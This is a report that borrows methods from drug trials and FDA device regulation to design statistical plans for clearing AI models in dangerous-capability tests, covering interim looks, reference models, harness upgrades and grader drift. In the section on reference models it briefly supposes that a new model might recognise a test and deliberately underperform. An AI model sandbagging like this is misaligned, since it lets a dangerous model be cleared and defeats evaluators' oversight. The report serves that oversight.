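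This makes the final limit stricter, 25 instead of 30. A model at 10% would still be cleared within 200 tasks more than 90% of the time, but a model at 15% would be cleared about 40% of the time, compared with 55% in the fixed test. The tester can improve on this by adjusting the bet as results come in, as long as each bet is set before the next task. A request for another 100 tasks no longer causes a problem, because the tester keeps multiplying the same stake.

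A confidence sequence presents the same kind of evidence in the form of a range. After every task, the tester recalculates the range of success rates compatible with the results, and there is a 95% chance that every range in the series contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only at a single look chosen in advance. Once the entire range lies below 20%, the tester can clear the model.

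Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's outputs before and after a change such as fine-tuning. The test can raise an alarm at any point, and in trials on toxic language and translation quality it detected meaningful shifts with a few hundred examples. But its null hypothesis is that behaviour has changed by no more than a set tolerance, so it limits the chance of a false alarm. A clearance test built on e-values would need the opposite null hypothesis, as in the example above.

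Anytime-valid methods deal only with the number of looks. Like the fixed test, they give no protection against weak elicitation.

### E20 and the argument over justification

Drug regulators do not yet have a final international guideline on interim looks and other adaptations. The concept paper for that guideline, ICH E20, dates from November 2019, according to slides from EFSPI (2025), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians. ICH endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025 and sent it out for comment. A year later, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) listed E21, E22 and E23, but not E20, as the efficacy guidelines that ICH said were making good progress.

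The ICH Assembly met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026. GMP Publishing's *ICH*, a trade notice, reports that the Assembly adopted a guideline on the stability of medicines, "among other things". The notice does not name E20, so it leaves open whether the Assembly adopted it. Companies should treat the June 2025 text of E20 as a draft until ICH lists it as final.

The main dispute is about how much companies should have to justify an adaptive design. The draft calls for "a clear and compelling justification", including a comparison with alternatives such as fixed designs. EFPIA, which represents drug companies in Europe, objected that this burden is one-sided because fixed designs often need justifying too (European Medicines Agency, *Overview of comments received*, 2026). Researchers who plan no interim look may spend patients' time and research money on a treatment that does not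 work, and learn only at the end that they should have stopped long before.

The statisticians' federation agreed. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that its members thought justifying an adaptive design seemed to take much more effort than justifying a fixed one, even for a standard group sequential trial. Berry Consultants made the same complaint in October 2025, and several paragraphs of EFPIA's comments match the firm's text almost word for word, so those paragraphs should not count as independent support. All these groups also have an interest in less paperwork.

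The two sides disagree less about simple interim looks than the comments suggest. ICH accepts that a carefully planned look, with stopping rules written in advance and an independent committee to see the results, may add very little uncertainty. It has stronger doubts about trials that change several features at once. ACRO, a trade association for companies that run trials on behalf of drug firms, proposed as a compromise that the amount of comparison depend on the scale of the adaptation.

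Berry Consultants also objected to how loosely the draft treats the rules. They counted 25 uses of "anticipated", mostly in passages implying that a committee may depart from a rule in the plan. ICH prefers statistical methods that stay valid when this happens, so that a committee can respond to an unexpected safety problem. Berry Consultants replied that such methods can be so conservative that the trial needs more patients, and that readers can no longer tell whether the company fixed the design in advance or only listed some options.

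An AI evaluation plan can avoid most of this conflict by making the clearance limits binding and the futility rule advisory. Testers who see something alarming in the transcripts can then refuse clearance at any score, which cannot increase false clearance, but they can never grant clearance when the score is above the limit.

EFPIA's demand for equal treatment also makes sense for AI. A developer should have to show the error rate and the chance of clearing a safe model whether it proposes a halfway look or a fixed test. For the fixed 200-task plan, these figures would show how often it holds back a model at 15%. The O'Brien-Fleming look saves an average of 45 tasks when testing a model at 10%, and the developer could use that saving to set a higher maximum number of tasks for the borderline models that need it.

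## Adding and dropping tests under one agreed framework

Stopping rules govern a single test. A plan that covers several years of AI models will also need to add new tests and drop some old ones. Medical researchers handle the same problem with a master protocol, a single plan for several linked studies that share hospitals, staff, procedures and often a control group. They can then add a treatment without setting up a new trial.

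### Three forms of master protocol

The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, describes three kinds of trial that can use a master protocol. A basket trial tests one drug in several diseases, and an umbrella trial tests several drugs in one disease. A platform trial keeps running while drugs enter and leave. Testing one AI model for several hazards resembles a basket trial, but a plan that allows both models and hazards to come and go is closer to a platform trial. By July 2022, researchers had registered 127 platform trials with 823 arms (groups of patients assigned to the same treatment), according to *Platform trials* (Mahar, Webb and colleagues, 2025).

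Many platform trials divide their paperwork by how often it should change. The Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (2024) describes ASCOT ADAPT, a COVID-19 trial with a core protocol for the overall design, a statistical appendix for the models and stopping criteria, and a separate appendix for each group of treatments. The *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* recommends ideally never changing the core protocol or the statistical appendix, though researchers can modify them with approval. To add a treatment, researchers write a new appendix, so reviewers can concentrate on that document.

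Mahar and colleagues warn that designing and simulating a platform can take many months, which is worthwhile only if the platform will be used to answer enough questions. Precision Promise, a pancreatic cancer platform described in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, attracted only two drugs between 2020 and 2024, and neither worked. AI testers, by contrast, are unlikely to run short of models to test.

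### RECOVERY

RECOVERY is a British trial of treatments for hospital patients, run by the University of Oxford. Its investigators finished the first protocol on 13 March 2020 and enrolled the first COVID-19 patient six days later. By June 2025, the protocol had reached version 28 (RECOVERY trial, 2025), and the trial had tested twenty COVID-19 treatments and moved on to influenza and other kinds of pneumonia.

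When the RECOVERY investigators open or close an arm, they issue a new version of one short protocol and leave most of the rest unchanged, rather than keeping a separate appendix for each treatment. But on 7 April 2020, less than three weeks after the first patient joined, they also changed a core part of the protocol, replacing death in hospital with death within 28 days as the main outcome.

Under the RECOVERY trial's *Data Monitoring Committee Charter* (2024), an independent committee sees the results for each treatment and advises the steering committee, which changes the trial's arms but normally does not see those results. The independent committee must judge whether the evidence on deaths is strong enough to change treatment nationally and globally, and the charter sets no numerical stopping rule.

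In *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022), the committee's members described how they applied this. They assumed they would recommend stopping early for benefit only if deaths fell by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. With a threshold that high, even twenty looks at the data would barely raise the false positive rate.

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, was the hardest early case. On 13 May 2020, with 1,387 patients assigned to it, the committee saw slightly more deaths than under usual care, but the difference could have been chance, and it let the arm continue. On 22 May, the Lancet published a non-randomised study linking the drug to 34% higher mortality. The UK medicines regulator told the investigators to stop recruiting and asked to see the death figures for each group. The committee refused to release them,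 and recruitment continued after discussions. By 4 June, the data had effectively ruled out even a modest benefit. The investigators closed the arm on 5 June, the same day the Lancet retracted the study. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports final death rates of 27.0% with the drug and 25.0% without.

The test of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, closed on 8 June because it had reached its planned size of 2,000 patients. An interim analysis on 28 May had already shown 14% fewer deaths, but also possible harm to patients who did not need oxygen, so the committee wanted complete follow-up before anyone announced a result. In the final analysis, dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among others receiving oxygen, but not among patients who needed no oxygen.

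| Treatment | Opened | Closed | Basis for closing | Deaths within 28 days: treatment, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | March 2020 | June 2020 | Committee's advice: benefit ruled out | 27.0%, 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone | March 2020 | June 2020 | Planned size reached | 22.9%, 25.7% |
| Lopinavir-ritonavir | March 2020 | June 2020 | Committee's advice: no benefit | 23%, 22% |
| Azithromycin | April 2020 | November 2020 | Enough patients | 22%, 22% |
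| Tocilizumab | April 2020 | January 2021 | Planned size reached | 31%, 35% |
| Convalescent plasma | May 2020 | January 2021 | Committee's advice: benefit unlikely | 24%, 24% |
| Colchicine | November 2020 | March 2021 | Committee's advice: benefit unlikely | 21%, 21% |

RECOVERY shows that a trial can open and close arms quickly without fixed numerical rules, as long as the people making the changes can't see which treatment is doing best. AI testers usually see scores as they arrive, so they need written rules more.

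### Long-running platforms and probability rules

STAMPEDE, a trial of treatments for advanced prostate cancer, opened in 2005 with a control arm and five treatment arms. In 2011, its researchers closed two arms containing the painkiller celecoxib after a planned interim analysis showed too little benefit. Later that year they added abiraterone, a hormone-blocking drug, followed by radiotherapy in 2013, a combination of enzalutamide and abiraterone in 2014, the diabetes drug metformin in 2016 and oestrogen patches in 2017. Docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug and one of the original treatments, raised median survival from 71 to 81 months, and abiraterone raised three-year survival from 76% to 83%.

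As docetaxel became part of standard care, STAMPEDE's control patients began to receive it. The researchers therefore compared patients on each new treatment with control patients who had joined the trial during the same period.

Other platforms use Bayesian rules, which open or close arms according to the probability that a treatment works, given the data so far. REMAP-CAP has tested treatments for severe pneumonia since 2016. By 2025 it covered 66 interventions in 18 groups, called domains, and could assign one patient to a treatment in each of several domains. For COVID-19 drugs, it declared a treatment effective once the probability that it improved the odds of a better outcome exceeded 99%, and declared futility once the probability that any improvement in those odds was below 20% exceeded 95%.

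In November 2020, tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, passed the test for effectiveness, with a 99.75% probability that it worked. RECOVERY's committee saw only a press release that didn't give the size of the effect, and recommended that RECOVERY's own tocilizumab arm continue. The final results from 4,116 RECOVERY patients confirmed the benefit and showed that it extended to patients already taking dexamethasone.

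Since 2010, I-SPY 2 has tested drugs given before breast cancer surgery. It estimates the chance that a drug would succeed in a later trial of 300 patients. A drug "graduates" if that chance reaches 85% for at least one of ten tumour profiles, and is dropped if it falls below 10% for all of them. No drug gets more than about 120 patients. A combination of veliparib and carboplatin graduated for triple-negative breast cancer. In a later, larger trial, 53% of patients given both drugs with standard chemotherapy had no remaining invasive cancer, compared with 58% of those given carboplatin without veliparib. I-SPY 2 had tested the two drugs only in combination, so it could not show that veliparib added no benefit.

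The invented plan of 200 break-in tasks could also use a probability rule. If the testers initially consider every success rate equally likely, a score of 30 gives a 96% probability that the model's true success rate is below the 20% threshold. A 99% rule like REMAP-CAP's would lower the limit to 26.

### Correcting for the number of arms

Every treatment a platform adds creates another chance of a false positive. The FDA generally does not ask researchers to correct for this, because they could have tested the same drugs in separate trials without correction. It makes an exception for closely related treatments, such as several doses of one drug.

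Sharing a control group makes false positives more likely to occur together. Suppose three useless drugs each have a 5% chance of a false positive, and all the groups are the same size. Separate trials have a 14.3% chance of producing at least one false positive and a 0.7% chance of producing two or more. With one shared control group, those chances are about 11.8% and 2.7%. If the control patients happen to do badly, every drug looks better than it is. The FDA suggests assigning more patients to the control group to reduce this risk.

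### Using earlier patients as controls

When a drug joins a platform late, the trial already has control patients who enrolled before it arrived, known as non-concurrent controls. Using their data shortens the trial and reduces the number of new patients needed, and *Developing generic templates to shape the future* notes that the potential gain in statistical power is larger the later a drug joins. But care may have changed since those patients enrolled. After June 2020, British hospitals gave dexamethasone to COVID-19 patients on oxygen. A drug tested that autumn against control patients from April could look effective only because its patients were also getting dexamethasone.

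Lee and Wason (2020), in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, simulated the problem 100,000 times for each of a range of scenarios. Their trial began with one treatment and a control group, each of 550 patients, and added a second treatment partway through. They let all patients' results improve over time by between 0.02 and 0.08 standard deviations. When they used all the controls without adjustment, even drift this small could push the false-positive rate above its 5% target. For example, if the second treatment joins at the halfway point and also gets 550 patients, and results jump by 0.08 standard deviations when it joins, the standard formula gives a false-positive rate of about 16%.

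They concluded that researchers who need strict control of errors should not use earlier controls. Adjusting for a jump between the two periods removed the bias but also most of the benefit of the extra data.

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, found more to gain. Their method uses the first treatment, which patients received in both periods, as a bridge. If its average result rose by two points between the periods, the model adds two points to the earlier controls before combining them with the later ones:

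estimated control result = (1 − *w*) × later controls + *w* × (earlier controls + change in first treatment)

The weight *w* depends on the number of patients in each group. When the control group and the first treatment group have equal numbers in both periods, *w* is 0.25, and the estimate has 25% less variance than one based on later controls alone. But the method works only if time affects every group equally on the model's scale. If outcomes in the first treatment group improved for reasons that did not affect the controls, the false-positive rate can rise.

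The FDA wants the main comparison to use only patients who could have received the new drug when they joined, and RECOVERY follows the same rule. The agency allows exceptions in rare circumstances, such as when a disease has too few patients, but companies must agree the method with it before the trial starts. This prevents them from asking to add control patients who joined earlier after seeing that the current ones make their drug look bad.

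### A core and modules for an AI plan

An AI evaluation plan can use the same division, with a fixed core and a module for each hazard.

| Part | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The level of danger that counts, the 5% limit on false clearance, the decision that follows each result, and what testers must report | By amendment |
| Statistical appendix | Formulas for limits, interim looks and excluded tasks | By amendment |
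| Hazard module | Tasks, harness, elicitation effort, scoring, and the threshold as a success rate | Opens and closes under rules in the core |
| Reference list | Older models that testers rerun, with their past scores | Updated when a model joins or leaves |

The core defines the dangerous level in words, such as "enough help to make an unskilled attacker dangerous". Each module has its own numerical threshold for that level, since a success rate of 20% may be right for break-ins but not for biology questions.

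Suppose one party wants a new module on telephone fraud. The core could require a written description of the threat and an explanation of why no existing module covers it. It could also require enough tasks to clear a model whose true success rate is half the threshold at least 90% of the time, and to clear a model at or above the threshold less than 5% of the time. If the threshold is 20%, 120 tasks would be enough, with a model cleared if it succeeds on 16 or fewer. The testers would try the module on older models, and the parties would sign off on the threshold before the new model took the test.

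Rules for closing modules need more care than rules for closing trial arms in medicine. Researchers can close a drug's arm when they have an answer, because the drug will stay the same. Clearing one AI model is weak evidence about the next, so even a long run of clearances is no reason to close a module. Better reasons are that another module now covers the same threat, or that the developer has agreed to apply the full safeguards to every future model, so the result no longer affects any decision. In either case, the closure should start with the next model, so that a developer can't argue that a test is obsolete while its current model is failing it.

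If a model needs clearance in every module before release, the plan does not need to correct for the number of modules. A model exactly at the threshold for break-ins still has only a 4.3% chance of passing that module, however many others there are. But each added module makes a model below the threshold more likely to fail at least one. A model with a true rate of 15% in each of five modules like the break-in test would pass all five only about 5% of the time, assuming independent results. Using 500 tasks in each module, with a limit of 84, would raise that to about 53%.

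The answer changes if clearance in one module lets the developer drop the safeguards for that hazard alone. The risk of at least one false clearance then grows with the number of modules, as it does when a developer can release any checkpoint that passed. Under the FDA's reasoning, this added risk would be acceptable because each module tests a separate question. A cautious plan would still divide the 5% between modules, since the public bears the combined risk.

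### Rerunning reference models

The nearest AI equivalent to a concurrent control is a set of older reference models that testers rerun alongside each new model. Their weights don't change, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. For example, a software update may have broken one of the simulated networks, or the automated grader may have become stricter.

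Suppose three reference models together solved 180 of 600 break-in attempts (30%) in January, but only 132 (22%) in June. The fall is about 3.2 standard errors, too large to blame on luck. A new model tested in June solves 28 of 200 tasks (14%), which would normally be enough for clearance. Adding back the eight percentage points gives 22%. If the testers instead assume that the fault reduced every model's odds of success by the same proportion, the corrected figure is 19.8%. One estimate is above the threshold and the other just below it, so Bofill Roig and colleagues' condition about scale matters here. Under a limit of 15%, neither figure would justify clearance. The safer rule is to withhold clearance, find the fault and rerun the test, without basing a decision on either correction.

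Reference models should have success rates near the threshold, because the score of a model that solves nothing can't fall when a test becomes harder. The testers also need lasting access to the exact weights, which a developer's online service may not provide. Rerunning three reference models on all 200 tasks raises the total from 200 attempts to 800, so for expensive tests the parties may prefer to rerun a random sample and accept that they will miss smaller shifts.

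Reference models can't do everything that control patients do. Randomisation makes the treatment and control groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured, and larger groups make the match closer. Testers choose reference models from those available, all of which are older than the model under test. Adding more improves the estimate of how the test has changed for old models, but may not show how it has changed for the new one.

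That difference could hide a dangerous capability. If a harness update cuts off attempts after two hours, the reference scores of old models that always gave up within an hour won't change, but a new model that would have succeeded in the third hour could fail. A new model might also recognise the test and hold back, which the older models' scores would not reveal. Stable reference scores are therefore a reason to trust the test setup, but testers still need to read the new model's transcripts before they clear it.

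## Getting changes authorised in advance

Testers can authorise a harness upgrade before they know which version they will move to, by agreeing on what the upgrade may change and which check it must pass. Manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI have a similar need, because they want to keep improving software that a regulator has already reviewed. In the United States, they can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.

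Without a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lifted that requirement for changes that follow an authorised plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for a plan covering an AI-enabled device, and the FDA's August 2025 reissue recommends the same three.

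### The three parts of a change control plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states whether software or people will make each change, whether every device will get the same version, and how often updates will come. In one of the guidance's invented examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms.

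The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four subjects:

- Data: how the manufacturer will collect new cases, establish the right answer for each one, and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data.
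- Performance tests: the measures, the statistical analysis and the acceptance criteria. The alarm software must give significantly fewer false alarms, and the share of unstable patients it detects may fall by no more than a set margin.
- Update procedure: how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it afterwards.

The performance tests should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If a manufacturer checked only against the previous version, small losses could add up to a large one without any update failing its test. Congress took a similar precaution for the many devices that reach the US market because their makers show they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the makers must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed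 before any updates under the plan.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then combined with the others. The same exercise would help people who write AI evaluation plans. For example, a new harness might cut off long command outputs, and a new prompt might have the model print whole files. Either change could be harmless alone, but together they could hide the text the model needs to find.

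### What a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change a device's purpose, and the FDA believes it should generally not change the patients or conditions the device is approved for. In one FDA example, software helps primary care staff assess images of skin lesions, and the plan lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The plan doesn't cover a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use themselves, so either would need a new submission.

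An improvement can also fall outside a plan. In another of the alarm scenarios, the manufacturer retrains the software and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this without going back to the FDA, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

If an update misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. But it may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a server crashed, but the manufacturer is investigating its own failure and has an interest in finding an unrelated cause.

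A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new authorisation before releasing the change. If it releases the change without one, the device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, preferably with the edits marked.

### Fibresolve, version 2

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Under the plan, the software's maker, IMVARIA, built a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

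*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA staff, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The protocol required version 2 to meet the original performance targets and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
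|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since the lower ends of both intervals are far above −10. The results don't show that it is better, because both intervals include zero.

IMVARIA set a generous margin, based on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For detection, that lower end was 31%, so an update could in principle miss about a quarter of the patients version 1 had caught and still count as no worse. A smaller study of the original device produces a wider interval, so this method allows a looser margin when there is less evidence about the device.

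IMVARIA had also validated version 1 on the same 300 patients. None of them appeared in the training data, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing them did not provide a new, independent validation. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) warns that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this.

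### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had one. The first of these dates from the third quarter of 2023, although a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), traces the earliest plans to 2020. For most of the period, manufacturers had no final guidance from the FDA, which issued it in December 2024.

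*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) says that 90% of the plans reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. About 12 of the 43 plans lacked at least one of these. Since the study looked at public reporting, some of the missing parts may be in the plans but unpublished. Even so, doctors and patients can't check an update against criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders would have the same problem if an AI developer announced its evaluation plan without the acceptance limits.

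Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. They counted plans, not the updates made under them, so their figures don't show whether the plans have made devices better or safer.

### Generative AI and changes made by someone else

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asked for comments by 19 October. It has less standing than draft guidance. Its main addition on change control is to consider changes made by someone other than the manufacturer. Many new devices run on another company's general-purpose language model, which that company may update at any time.

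Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a range of possible controls. Manufacturers might only have to record some changes, but would need FDA authorisation before making others. Change control plans are one option in between. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to a supplier's model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a blunter method that this consultancy for device makers proposed to the FDA in 2024. The manufacturer would rerun a performance test every night and look for unexpected shifts.

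The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmark tests. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has accepted this kind of trade-off in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz adds that current quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, whereas the performance of generative AI can drift without any distinct change.

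AI testers depend on outside suppliers too, especially if their automated grader is a commercial language model. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that an update to the underlying model creates a new version of the grader even if the product's name stays the same. They cite an audit of three commercial systems that write medical notes, where changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An evaluation plan should therefore name the exact version of the grader and its instructions, and require testers to use the grader to rescore a fixed set of human-graded attempts before each run.

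### Plans for factories and for the EU

ICH Q12, a 2019 guideline on managing medicines after approval, describes a similar tool for manufacturing changes, the post-approval change management protocol. A company planning to move production to another factory, for example, submits the tests it will run and the results it will accept. Once the regulator has approved the protocol, the company runs the tests and reports the results, often through a lighter procedure than the change would otherwise need. Depending on the risk, the regulator may still have to approve the change itself. Under an FDA device plan, by contrast, the manufacturer normally documents the results in its own quality system and goes ahead with the change.

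The EU's AI Act will require a new conformity assessment whenever a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not say how detailed the definition must be, so a provider could try to cover almost any retraining with a vague sentence. An evaluation plan that allows "suitable prompting" has the same weakness.

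### Changing the test instead of the product

All these instruments let a company change a product as long as the product passes a test fixed in advance. People revising an evaluation plan need permission to change the test itself. The FDA's guidance treats these two kinds of change differently. In one example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining.

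A device maker's change control plan holds the test fixed, so any change in the score must come from the product. Testers can use the same kind of plan to change the harness if they instead hold the models fixed, by running a bridging study on the reference models. Any change in the score must then come from the harness. Testers can keep the plan's list of permitted changes, its preset acceptance limit, its comparison with the original version and its rule for failed updates.

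The idea of improvement carries over less well to AI evaluations. A better diagnostic device gives more right answers, and in the Fibresolve study surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis for 94.7% of patients. Testers have no such independent record of what an AI model can do. A new harness may raise scores by letting models use their tools properly or by exposing the hidden text. It may lower them by closing that leak or by breaking a tool. For a clearance test, the dangerous error is an unjustified fall in scores, so the acceptance limit should restrict how far they may drop. A large rise should prompt testers to look for leaks.

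The margin also needs to be much smaller. If the hypothetical plan of 200 break-in tasks used Fibresolve's ten-point margin, a new harness could make a model with a true success rate of 20% perform like one with a rate of 10%. The testers would then clear that model 99% of the time.

### A model clause for a harness upgrade

The clause below applies to the invented plan. The figures are illustrative.

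| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The test coordinator may adopt a new version of the harness if a supplier withdraws a component or a new model cannot use the old interface. The tasks, scoring, tools, time limits and computing budget must stay the same. The coordinator must decide before the new model's scored run begins. |
| Test | Three named reference models attempt all 200 tasks twice with the old version and twice with the new one. The coordinator sends the results to all parties before the scored run. |
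| Acceptance limit | The coordinator may adopt the new version only if the results rule out, at the 5% level, a fall in the success rate of two percentage points or more. This applies to comparisons with the version in use and with the version first agreed. Afterwards, a model needs 26 successes or fewer out of 200 for clearance, instead of 30. |
| Fallback | If the new version misses the limit, testers keep the old one. If the old one no longer works, nobody may clear a model until the parties have agreed an amendment. |

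The scope excludes shorter time limits and smaller budgets because the harm they do may not show up with older reference models. It also excludes scoring changes because a new grader needs its own check against human graders. The results are sent to the other parties, as in the second step of ICH Q12, but those parties don't have to approve every upgrade.

Suppose the reference models succeed in 360 of 1,200 attempts (30%) with the old harness and 356 with the new one, a fall of 0.3 percentage points. Each attempt with the old harness is paired with one by the same model at the same task with the new harness. If 10% of the pairs have different results, the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the change is −1.8 points, and the upgrade passes. With 348 successes on the new harness, the fall would be one point and the lower end −2.5, so the testers would keep the old harness.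 The calculation assumes the pairs are independent, and testers would need more attempts if they are not.

The clearance limit has to fall because an upgrade can pass and still lower scores a little. If it lowered the score of a model at the threshold by two points, the model would perform like one at 18%, and testers would clear it about 16% of the time under the old limit of 30. A limit of 26 keeps that chance below 5%. The parties can choose a different margin, but any margin requires either running extra attempts or failing to clear some safe models.

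| Largest fall allowed | Clearance limit out of 200 | Chance of clearing a model at 15% | Pairs of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 30 | 55% | none |
| 1 point | 28 | 39% | about 4,700 |
| 2 points | 26 | 25% | about 1,200 |
| 3 points | 24 | 14% | about 520 |

With the number of attempts in the last column, an upgrade that doesn't affect scores has about a 70% chance of passing. Even the two-point margin takes 2,400 attempts, twelve times as many as the test itself. Where that costs too much, it is usually better to keep a working copy of the old harness for as long as possible. A developer whose models tend to score around 15% might choose to pay for the larger comparison, since it would benefit from the higher clearance limit.

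Comparing each upgrade with the first agreed version stops small falls from accumulating. If five upgrades in a row each passed despite lowering scores by one percentage point, a model with a true rate of 20% would score like one at 15%. Testers would clear it 25% of the time, even with the stricter limit of 26.

The clause also leaves out the FDA's allowance for repeating a failed test. An upgrade that really lowers scores by two points has a 5% chance of passing a single test, and close to a 10% chance of passing if the coordinator can repeat a failed one. If a server fails during the comparison, the coordinator can repeat the interrupted attempts under the plan's existing rule, without discarding the completed ones.

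The fallback is the part that differs most from the medical version. Doctors can usually keep using the old device if an update fails, but when a harness upgrade fails, the old harness may already be unusable, perhaps because a supplier has withdrawn a component. A developer close to a release date would then have a strong argument for accepting the new harness anyway, unless the plan already requires the release to be delayed.

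## Measuring what a change of harness, prompt or scoring does

A limit on how far an upgrade may lower scores works only if testers can measure the drop. They also need some idea of what to expect, because a model's score can shift a lot when only the test set-up changes.

### From prompt formats to agents

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues gave language models the same questions in layouts that differed only in details such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts.

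Scoring software caused similar confusion that year. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looked into why its leaderboard disagreed with published results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Another Meta model, LLaMA-65B, scored about 64% with two common versions of the scoring code and 49% with a third. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, while the third compared its probabilities for the full answers.

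Wording still affects today's agents, which take many steps and use tools, unlike those models, which answered in one step. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers reworded instructions without changing their meaning, altered data formats and introduced faults such as timeouts. Agents often coped with the faults, but a simple rewording could make them fail or act differently. The same agent also frequently got different results from identical runs, so testers who run each version of a test only once can easily mistake chance for an effect of the change.

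The Princeton researchers also found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that solved a task and was confident that it had looked overconfident when it was graded against a wrong key. On tasks with verified keys, nearly every agent's predictions of its own success were more accurate. An error that lowers all agents' scores alike barely changes their ranking, but it can determine whether a model passes a fixed threshold.

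Computing budgets, time limits and the company hosting a model can also affect its score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page kept by the Berkeley research non-profit METR, describes how METR's testers cap the time and amount of text each attempt may use, then check whether the model had enough text to work with. For models with public weights, they first look for a host that runs the model correctly and consistently. Skipping such checks could do as much harm as weak elicitation. If a time limit cut off a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded, a model that should score 20%, the invented plan's threshold, would score 15%.

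### METR's new tasks and new software

METR measures the ability of AI models as a time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time.

In January 2026 METR changed both the tasks and the harness. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or updated were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

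Some horizons changed a lot. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the estimated doubling time of the best models' horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and attributes this to updating the set without rigid selection criteria.

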